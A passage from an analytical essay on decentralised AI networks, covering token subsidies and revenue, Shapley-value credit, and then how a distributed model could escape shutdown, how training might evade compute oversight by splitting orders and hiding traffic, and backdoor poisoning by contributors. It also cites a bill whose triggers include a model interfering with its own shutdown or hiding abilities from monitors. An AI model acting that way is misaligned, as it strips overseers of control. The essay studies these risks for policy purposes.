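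Validators typically pass on about 82 per cent of their rewards, or about $108 million a year, to the people who stake with them. Stakers earn this mainly for holding tokens, and much of it only makes up for dilution, because the supply of TAO grows by about 12 per cent a year. Staking on root yields at most about 10 per cent. Holders who don't stake lose about a tenth of their share of the network each year.

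Companies that buy TAO as an investment depend on the same rewards. Nasdaq-listed TAO Synergies bought 29,899 TAO for $10 million, according to The Block's *xTAO reveals Bittensor holdings worth $16 million, largest among publicly listed companies*. Its annual filing for 2025 reported revenue of $299,061 and a net loss of $28.7 million, according to tenk.fyi's *TAO Synergies Inc*.

Subnet owners can make money from tokens without earning much from customers. Rayon Labs' three subnets, including Chutes, received 23.7 per cent of all emissions in March 2026. The standard owner's share of 18 per cent of that would be worth about $14 million a year, several times what Chutes earned from customers. Templar, Covenant AI's training subnet, had no outside revenue when Pine Analytics looked at it that month, but Covenant AI sold alpha tokens from its three subnets for more than $10 million in April.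 The sales cut the price of those tokens by as much as 40 per cent almost at once, and the remaining holders bore the loss.

Customers' money can reach token holders through buybacks. Gaspar reports that Chutes and Lium, another large subnet, spent all or most of their revenue buying back their own tokens, called alpha. This helped anyone selling alpha, including miners, and brought the subnets more emissions, because the rules at the time rewarded subnets for money flowing in.

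Token holders may also have to share the income with shareholders. Manifold Labs, the company behind Targon, raised $10.5 million from investors. Gaspar warns that when a team has outside investors, or has made no promise to its token holders, the business may succeed without the token gaining value.

### Gensyn's trading fees

Gensyn has moved away from selling computing power. Its transparency filing, published by Blockworks, describes AI "oracles", models that judge real events so that blockchain programs can act on the answer. Their first use is to settle bets on Delphi, Gensyn's market app.

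Delphi takes a protocol fee of 0.5 per cent of the money traded, and the market's creator gets 1.5 per cent if the market settles successfully, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). Gensyn uses the protocol fee to buy its own token, then destroys 70 per cent of the tokens it buys, puts 29 per cent into its treasury and gives 1 per cent to whoever triggers the purchase.

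Traders pay these fees in a digital currency tied to the dollar, so the fees count as outside income, but the amounts are probably small. One sports market on the test network drew $4.88 million of trading, according to Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* (2026). The same volume in real money would earn the protocol $24,400 and the market's creators $73,200.

Gensyn's supply is fixed at 10 billion tokens, so it has no emissions in Bittensor's sense. However, only 13.08 per cent were in circulation at launch, and releasing more affects buyers much as issuing new tokens would. Own Your Mind reports that investors and the team hold 54.6 per cent, locked for a year and then released evenly over the next two. Those releases come to about 228 million tokens a month, worth $5 million at August's price of $0.022 (MEXC, *Gensyn प्राइस विश्लेषण*, 2026). Delphi would need about $1 billion of trading a month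 for its fees to buy that many tokens.

Gensyn's token traded at $0.1034 on its first day, 29 April, and fell 80 per cent in eight weeks, according to CoinGecko (2026). Investors in Gensyn's October 2025 round had valued all the tokens together at $1 billion, or 10 cents each, so by August they also had large losses on paper, though earlier investors had paid less.

People who took part in Gensyn's test network, which trained more than 230,000 models, were supposed to share 2 per cent of the tokens. Gensyn paid this as a bonus on tokens they bought in its public sale, with larger bonuses for larger purchases. Contributors therefore had to buy tokens to be paid for work they had already done. Investors have mainly funded Gensyn, which has raised more than $78 million since 2020.

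### Networks and companies paid in ordinary money

Prime Intellect sells hosted training, inference and computing power. Its clearest recent figures are for Prime Agent, a program that writes software. Users downloaded it more than 300,000 times between August and October 2026. It had processed more than 8 trillion text tokens, according to *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026).

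Usage is a poor measure of revenue because it can include a company's own use. Prime Intellect used more than 200 billion text tokens from its own inference service to rewrite the program, which brought in no outside money. The service ran GLM-5.3, from Z.ai's GLM family, so its sales are also separate from Prime Intellect's decentralised training. Any profit belongs to the company's shareholders, and the people who lent machines for INTELLECT-1 have no claim on it.

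Darkbloom, a network from Eigen Labs, uses Macs that people lend it to answer customers' questions. During its public trial, it gives the Macs' owners everything customers pay for inference. It pays no token rewards, so the owners' earnings don't depend on a token's price.

Darkbloom contributors' earnings depend on the price of inference. *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the 50 highest earners made a median of about $160 a month, and calculates that this would drop to $36.77 if earnings fell by 77 per cent, as the price of Anthropic's text tokens did between May and October 2026. Darkbloom runs open-weight models, whose prices may fall by a different amount. If a Mac drew 100 watts all month at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost about $11, leaving $26. A $2,000 machine would then take more than six years to pay for itself. Bankless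 judged that Darkbloom had too little revenue to make taking part worthwhile, though it praised the network for avoiding token subsidies.

### Paying for data

Data networks have an advantage over networks that train free models, because AI companies already pay for data. KGeN collects training data from people in 60 countries, and its *Revenue becomes Tokenomics* (2026) reports annualised revenue of $85.8 million in March 2026. The figure is KGeN's own, and the company has promised an independent audit.

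KGeN plans to spend part of its margin from AI customers on buying and destroying tokens, starting at $1.8 million a year, only about 2 per cent of its total revenue. It expects these purchases to reach $10 million when annual AI revenue reaches $50 million. If the ratio of purchases to AI revenue is the same now, AI customers bring in about $9 million a year, and most of KGeN's revenue comes from other business.

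KGeN began by destroying 22 million tokens, which it described as equal to 10 per cent of the tokens in circulation. Nobody had claimed or bought these tokens, so destroying them took nothing off the market. The later purchases would reward token holders, whether or not they supplied any data.

DATA Network, formerly Story, wants to pay contributors more directly. According to Asianet Newsable, apps on it could license people's photos, videos and voice recordings to AI laboratories and reward the people who supplied them. To judge whether contributors get value back, an outsider would need to know how much the laboratories paid in licence fees and how much of that reached contributors, which the price of the network's token would not show.

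### Dividing credit by contribution

A network with income still has to decide how much each contributor deserves. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing the proceeds of any joint project. A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount they add to the proceeds on joining, taken over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time. The values sum to the total proceeds.

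Suppose Ana and Ben hold identical copies of a medical text, and Cleo holds a legal one. A model trained on the medical text earns $60, one trained on the legal text earns $30, and one trained on both earns $90. Ana adds $60 if she joins before Ben and nothing if she joins after him, so her Shapley value is $30. Ben's and Cleo's are also $30.

A method that needs less computation removes one contributor at a time and measures how much income the model loses. Cleo would again get $30, but Ana and Ben would get nothing, because removing either one still leaves the model with the other's text. The remaining $60 would go unassigned, even though the model needed the medical text to earn it.

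Shapley values avoid that mistake, but people can cheat. If Ben registers his copy again under a false name, there are three identical copies and each gets $20, so Ben collects $40 and Ana's share falls to $20. A network with open entry would have to detect duplicate texts, including ones reworded to look new.

The exact calculation is also far too expensive. Twenty contributors can form 1,048,576 combinations, and each would need its own trained model. If each model cost the $0.9 million in rent estimated for Covenant-72B, the total would be nearly $1 trillion.

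In 2019 Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed estimating the values from a random sample of orders, which still means training a model many times. More recent methods estimate them during a single training run. At each step, they compare the direction in which one person's text pushes the weights with the direction that would most reduce the error on a set of test texts. They credit text that pushes the right way and add up the credit over the run. Gauntlet scored Covenant-72B's contributors in a similar way, but it scored each contributor's whole update rather than each piece of text.

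Any method that scores contributions by how much they lower a model's error depends on the test used to measure that error. If the test texts are in English, a rare collection of Māori recordings may score nothing. A contributor who knows the test can write text to match it. Lower average error is also only a rough guide to the income a contribution generates, because a small set of legal documents might bring in the customers who pay the most.

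Numerai, a hedge fund that combines stock market predictions from outside data scientists, can measure contributions more easily because the market later shows which predictions were right. It pays partly for how much each person's predictions add to the combined forecast, and its income comes from people who invest in the fund. There is no comparable score for contributions to a general language model.

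Code is even harder to value. To measure what the developers' late change to the Covenant-72B settings was worth, for example, somebody would have to repeat the rest of the run without it. A good training program also helps every later model that uses it, including rivals' models if the code is public. The model would be worthless without the program, so measuring the program's value by removing it would credit its author with the model's entire value. That is too much if somebody else could have written a similar program in a month.

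### The case for early subsidies

Supporters argue that emissions are an investment in a network that will earn money later. Companies do something similar when they sell below cost to attract users. Uber, for example, lost money for years before reporting its first annual operating profit in 2023. Gaspar makes the same comparison with AI laboratories that depend on venture capital.

Pine Analytics replies that Uber's subsidies helped it build a supply of drivers and habits that rivals could not easily copy. Chutes runs open-weight models that customers can get elsewhere through a similar interface, so they can leave when the price rises. Darkbloom's experience suggests this risk exists even without tokens, because cheaper data centres soon matched its prices.

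TAO Daily's *“The $TAO Bear Case” and the Rebuttal* argues that critics are wrong to treat Bittensor's emissions as direct payments to participants. The objection is fair, but participants still need buyers for the alpha tokens they receive.

Barry Silbert, whose company Digital Currency Group owns the Bittensor firm Yuma, sees the first signs of value flowing back to subnet tokens. Yuma reported that their combined value had reached a record 27 per cent of TAO's market value, according to The Block. This share reflects investors' expectations rather than customer payments. TAO Daily's *The Subnets With Actual Paying Customers* is more relevant evidence because it lists subnets that sell products, starting with Targon.

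Helium, a wireless network with a longer record, used token subsidies to help build a service people would pay for, but many of those who financed its early years lost money first. From 2019 it paid tokens to people who installed small radio transmitters at home. Hundreds of thousands had joined by 2022, but customers were paying only a few thousand dollars a month in total to send data. The token lost more than 90 per cent of its peak value, and many late buyers never recovered the cost of their equipment. Reporters later found that wallets linked to insiders had received almost half of the tokens issued in the first three months. Helium has since built a mobile phone network with paying subscribers, and large phone companies send some of their customers' traffic over it.

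Bitcoin shows that a network can survive for years without passing the test. From July to September 2026, its users paid miners about $21 million in fees, according to PSM's *Користувачі Біткоїна витратили майже $21 млн на комісії* (2026). At the current rate of 3.125 bitcoin per block, miners also received about 41,400 new coins, worth roughly $3.1 billion. After 17 years, fees were therefore less than 1 per cent of miners' earnings, and miners stayed because people still wanted to hold bitcoin.

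Even Bitcoin may have trouble paying for its security as its emissions shrink. Researchers at Cambridge Judge Business School cite the economist Raphael Auer, who found that each user has a reason to let others pay for security, so fees may stay too low. Filecoin, which has paid people in tokens to store data since 2020, collected only about $47,000 in transaction fees in 30 days, according to DefiLlama's *Revenue on Filecoin* (2026). That figure excludes anything customers paid storage providers directly.

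Confirming the defence would require outside income to rise in dollars for several years. The ratio of income to emissions is not enough by itself, because it doubles if the token's price halves, even with no new customers. For Bittensor, customers would have to pay about $132 million a year to replace the miners' default share of emissions, nearly nine times the top of Pine Analytics' range. If outside income doubled every year, it would reach that level in a little over three years from $15 million, or five and a half from $3 million.

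An auditor would also need to check that customers were not paying with emissions they had received themselves, and that the money reached the people supplying the machines. A miner who sold every token on the day it arrived should be able to pay for the chips, even after emissions fall. Gaspar expects the oldest subnets to start halving their own token rewards as early as 2027. If their customers and miners stay without a rise in the token's price to compensate, that would be good evidence that the subsidy worked.

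Subnets that sell computing power could pass this test. A subnet that trains models and gives them away would need either a sponsor to pay for the next model or a related service that people will buy.

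## Stopping the model and applying the law

A network that earns enough to keep its contributors may be impossible to switch off. Long named this the No-Off Problem in 2024 and called it the most significant long-term risk of his plan. A few managers can cut the power to a company's servers, and Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of a government order in June 2026. But a model run by a paid network keeps working as long as enough machines stay online to hold every part of it. Halting it would require owners in many countries to agree and act quickly.

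Money makes it harder for contributors to agree to stop, because those who leave give up their income and newcomers who want that income can take their places. Long also worries that a model that is good at influencing people could attract more machines to the network. A popular and profitable model would have the same effect, even without intentions of its own.

### Whether openness makes up for the risk

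Long still argues that a network like his would be safer overall than today's closed companies. Some steps in his argument are much stronger than others.

He expects the network's combined computing power to exceed any single company's. Developers would then gain more by cooperating than by racing, and would have less reason to neglect safety. But Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralised training runs to reach frontier scale this decade. Until they do, a network is one more competitor, and networks would also compete with each other for contributors.

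Long also thinks that small countries could own part of a model they could not afford to train alone. This is a benefit, though a country that supplied 2 per cent of the computing would get only about 2 per cent of the say. He adds that guaranteed access would reduce rivalry between states. But a government that wants a military advantage would gain little from a model its rivals can also use, so it would probably still build its own.

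Companies keep their training data and methods secret, so users can't rule out that somebody has poisoned a model to misbehave in particular situations. Long goes too far in claiming that public data, algorithms and changes would remove "this entire risk category". In an open network, the person most likely to poison the model is a contributor, and the checks used for Covenant-72B would probably have rewarded an update with a backdoor. Dangerous behaviour can also emerge from ordinary public data.

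His best argument is about misuse. Anybody who downloads a model's weights can strip out its safeguards, but a model that exists only in slices can't be changed without the network's approval. This is safer than releasing the weights if the slicing works as well on a live network as it does in simulation, but it is no safer than a company keeping the weights on its own servers.

Long therefore compares his network with closed companies on transparency and with released weights on misuse. The network may do better than each in that one respect, but that doesn't show that its total risk is lower than either's, especially since a closed company is much easier to stop.

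### Would the owners vote to stop?

Suppose a model will earn its owners $100 million and has a one in ten chance of causing $10 billion of damage to the public. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the owners ought to stop it. A contributor with a 1 per cent share would lose $1 million by stopping. If the damage fell evenly on 8 billion people, the contributor's expected loss from letting the model run would be about 12 cents.

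Owners have a stronger reason to stop a model that might kill them too. But they would first have to believe the warning, and earning money from the model gives them a motive to doubt it.

Voting to stop is still easier than walking out. A binding vote to stop ends everyone's income at once, and a small holder whose vote is unlikely to decide the result can follow their conscience with little risk to their own income. Someone who unplugs a machine loses the day's pay and achieves nothing if a newcomer replaces it. But the large holders, whose votes do decide the result, have the most to lose from stopping.

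Ethereum's history offers some evidence. In June 2016 a thief took about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum. About five weeks later most of the network adopted a change that reversed the theft. The network had time to do this only because the fund's rules delayed the thief's withdrawal. A minority rejected the change and kept running the old ledger, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

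In September 2022 Ethereum ended mining, and miners lost their income from it. The miners had no veto, and ordinary holders expected to benefit because the network would issue fewer new coins. A network can therefore stop an activity that pays its participants, at least when other people make the decision. Under Long's plan, the people who earn money from the model would also control the votes.

### Where a halt is still possible

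| Arrangement | Who could halt training | Who could halt use | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights (Covenant-72B) | Covenant AI, the scoring program's operator or the storage company | Nobody everywhere; hosts and cloud companies could refuse to run it | Every downloaded copy |
| Sliced model with a central service (Pluralis-8B run) | Pluralis | Pluralis, if it kept the first and last slices | Pluralis's saved copies |
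| Sliced model with no central operator (Long's plan) | Most contributors together, or saboteurs if checks are weak | Everyone who holds a copy of one slice | Slices that could reconnect |
| Marketplace of whole copies (Chutes on Bittensor) | Not applicable | Each miner; Bittensor's key holders can stop new TAO but not the machines | A complete copy with every miner |

Published weights can still be controlled to some extent. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a model for many users takes specialised chips, which are mostly in data centres that governments can reach. Controlling those chips would help against a danger that needs thousands of copies of a model, but it would do little about one person seeking help with a weapon, because a single server can run Covenant-72B.

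Kryś and colleagues look for two kinds of central control in a training network: a server that merges everyone's work and an organisation that assigns and monitors it. They found in 2025 that no network had fully removed both. The two large runs of 2026 had not done so either. Pluralis could have halted its run by refusing to renew the contributors' digital passes or by switching off its own machines.

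A sliced model without such a company would be much harder to stop. For example, a model might have 30 slices with 10 copies of each, spread over 300 machines. If half the machines left at random, the chance that any slice lost all its copies would be only about 3 per cent, and the network could then make new copies. In principle, 30 machines, each holding a different slice, could keep the model running. But the ten machines that hold the same slice could stop it by leaving together, although they are only 3 per cent of the network.

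Long describes an emergency measure that a government could use to stop a training run. If the network relies on deposits and occasional checks, the government could join under many names and submit bad work until the model stopped improving. Suppose a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $185 million over 100 days and is split into $8 tasks, about 231,000 a day. If 5 per cent of tasks are checked and the deposit is $350, each fake costs the saboteur about $8 on average. Submitting 100,000 fakes a day would cost $800,000 a day and tie up $35 million in deposits if checks took a day, which most governments could afford.

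A rival company could also sabotage training by submitting bad work, for worse reasons. The network might discard that work and return to a saved copy, and sabotaging training cannot stop a finished model. Long says sabotage also fails if checking work takes little computation and becomes nearly perfect. A network that can prevent cheating is therefore harder to stop, and Long thinks physically disrupting communications might then be the only option.

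He gives less attention to cutting off the network's funding. Contributors who rent chips have daily bills, and many would leave if exchanges stopped trading the network's token. People with idle gaming computers could continue for longer, as could a network whose customers pay in a currency tied to the dollar.

### What a stop rule would need

The best checklist for stopping a model is in a bill written for companies, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives in July. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model answering, cut off its users, suspend a particular user or pattern of use, and shut the model down. It also lists milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving users back to an earlier version. After an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the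 weights and records, warn users, and let the government verify that it had complied.

A network could build similar abilities into its software before training began, but it would have to settle in advance several matters that a company's managers can decide when the need arises.

The bill's triggers include a model that interferes with its own shutdown, hides an ability from its monitors, or does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage. Somebody must be able to see such events, so in a network where no machine handles all the traffic, the rule would have to give monitors access to records.

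The people who decide whether to stop the model should not earn money from it. A network could appoint nine people in different countries and let any five halt the model. It could also require the panel to renew its approval every week, so that the model would stop if the panel deadlocked. Bostrom has proposed a similar arrangement, in which data centres need continuing approval from several governments.

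The network could reserve one slice of the model for machines that the panel controls. Every answer must pass through every slice, so the panel could halt the model by switching those machines off, which a ledger entry declaring a halt would not do. The slicing method would have to prevent other contributors from copying that slice, and the panel would need spare machines so that a power cut did not halt the model by accident. A halt should leave the slice intact in case the panel has made a mistake.

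The bill gives a company 48 hours to ask officials to reconsider an order, which stays in force while they consider the request. A network could offer owners a similar appeal. It would also have to prevent them from abolishing the rule by a simple vote once the model was profitable, while still giving them a slow way to replace a corrupt panel.

This would return some power to a few people, which the founders of these projects wanted to avoid. A panel that can only veto has much less power than a company's board, though it could still demand favours in return for its approval. The rule would also apply only to that network. Others could take the public code, remove the rule and train a new model, if they could pay for it.

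### Why oversight depends on data centres

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which proposes a training method for consumer hardware, explains that governments find computing power convenient to control because they can detect it, measure it and deny it to people, and because only a few companies supply the best chips. None of this is true of an algorithm. According to Kryś and colleagues, the largest training runs already draw well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 homes. The chips that trained Covenant-72B drew roughly 0.14 megawatts in total, spread over about 17 sites at a time, so nobody would find them by looking at electricity use.

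Kryś and colleagues argue that scattered training could weaken oversight by spreading advanced abilities to more developers, making models harder to shut down, and helping people avoid rules that apply above a certain computing threshold. They call this last tactic compute structuring, by analogy with splitting a bank deposit to avoid a reporting limit. A developer could rent chips from several cloud companies and keep each order below the threshold. The companies might notice the traffic between their sites, but only if they shared information. INTELLECT-1's machines exchanged data once every 38 minutes, and a developer could make the exchanges even less frequent to hide the pattern.

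They recommend better identity checks on cloud customers, monitoring of workloads, and controls built into chips. They also suggest that export rules cover the networking equipment inside servers and the speed of chip memory. They think computing power still matters, because large companies can adopt any technique the networks invent and still have far more chips. They take no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad. Besides spreading power more widely, it might let hospitals or carmakers train models on private data without handing it over.

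How much this weakens oversight depends on scale. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre computing for a frontier model. Governments can watch those companies even if each spreads its chips over many sites.

A network of home computers would escape that list, but it would have to be enormous. Replacing the 39,000 H100s in a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take roughly 470,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards, before counting any losses from slow connections. Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. Plans based on large data centres therefore still cover the biggest training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this could change within a decade if distributed training keeps growing.

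*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends tracking chips, examining company accounts, protecting whistleblowers and limiting a cluster's memory as well as its computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development, published the paper. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that inspectors would very probably discover a secret training operation if they combined such methods.

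Governments would easily find a token network, because it has to advertise for contributors and record their payments on a public ledger. They would have more trouble deciding whom to order to stop and enforcing orders against contributors abroad.

Data-centre oversight is weakest for reinforcement learning, because scattered machines can do it well. A network that started from an open-weight model, as INTELLECT-2 did, might improve a dangerous ability with far less computing power than the model's original training used, at sites too small for anyone to monitor.

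### Who counts as the developer

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on a model's provider. The provider is the person, company or other body that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even for free. According to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, when several parties develop a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium, depending on the case.

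Covenant AI would almost certainly be the provider of Covenant-72B, because it organised the run and published the result. The guidelines treat a model that can generate text as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B is above that threshold, while Pluralis-8B and INTELLECT-1 are below it. The strictest duties start at 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times what Covenant-72B used.

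Free models with public weights are exempt from some of the paperwork below that higher line. A sliced model would not qualify, because nobody publishes its weights, so the Act treats Long's version of openness less favourably than an ordinary downloadable model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A network that did only the later stage of training would therefore often not count as a provider.

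Neither text specifies who is responsible for a project that anyone can join and nobody coordinates. The Act has no category for a person who lends a computer to a training run or holds a token in the resulting model. "Other body" might cover a whole network, but the Commission would still need somebody to receive its orders and pay its fines.

None of the main US federal bills had become law by December 2026, and they will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January unless it passes them. The table covers two House bills, the Kill Switch Act and the July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act.

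| Text | Who is responsible | Main thresholds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Whoever develops the model and puts it on the market; usually the coordinator of a joint project | 10²³ FLOP for a general-purpose model, 10²⁵ for the strictest duties | A network with no coordinator |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | An "entity" that trained the model or initiated its training | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Whether a network is an entity, and whose spending counts |
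| AI Kill Switch Act | An "entity" that operates the model and offers it to others | $100 million of computing and $500 million of yearly revenue | Who operates a sliced model |

The word "initiated" in the FRONTIER Act would probably cover a company that starts a network's training run. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) says the bill applies to "any entity", but the July text does not define "entity". It is unclear whether a contributor who did a thousandth of the work would have "trained" the model.

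The spending threshold leaves a larger gap. If contributors pay for their own chips, the organiser could oversee a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars while spending little itself. The bill counts the spending of companies under common control, which excludes independent contributors. It does not specify whether newly created tokens count as spending or, if they do, whose.

The limit of 10²⁶ operations would also miss some capable models. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below it. The July text would let officials raise the limit but not lower it, even though better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. In a network, however, slow connections waste computing, so a weaker model could exceed the limit.

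Under the Kill Switch Act, a marketplace provider that holds a whole copy of the model clearly operates it but would fall far below the revenue threshold. A contributor that holds one slice of the model can't answer a question with it alone. If the contributors together count as the operator, the bill does not specify which of them must obey an order. The bill also exempts non-commercial use.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two newer proposals. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, which raises the question of who would apply on a network's behalf. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most of the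 bill's other measures would take 18 months to start.

Where a statute leaves a gap, American courts have looked for the people behind the network. In 2023 a federal court in California ruled that Ooki DAO, a trading network run by its token holders, was an association that regulators could sue. Nobody appeared to defend it, and the court fined it about $640,000 and ordered its website taken offline. In 2024 another judge in the state let a lawsuit proceed on the theory that Lido DAO, a network for staking Ether, was a general partnership, with some of its large investors as partners. Partners can be personally liable for all of a partnership's debts, so a contributor to a shared AI model who was treated as a partner might receive a small share of the income but owe a much larger share of the damages.

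Applying the law to the program itself has been harder. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Use fell sharply, but the programs kept running on Ethereum. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that nobody owned the programs that could no longer be changed, so the sanctions law did not cover them. Those programs cost almost nothing to keep online, but an AI model needs chips and electricity every day. Officials who can't shut down the model can still go after the people who collect the money to pay for its chips and electricity.
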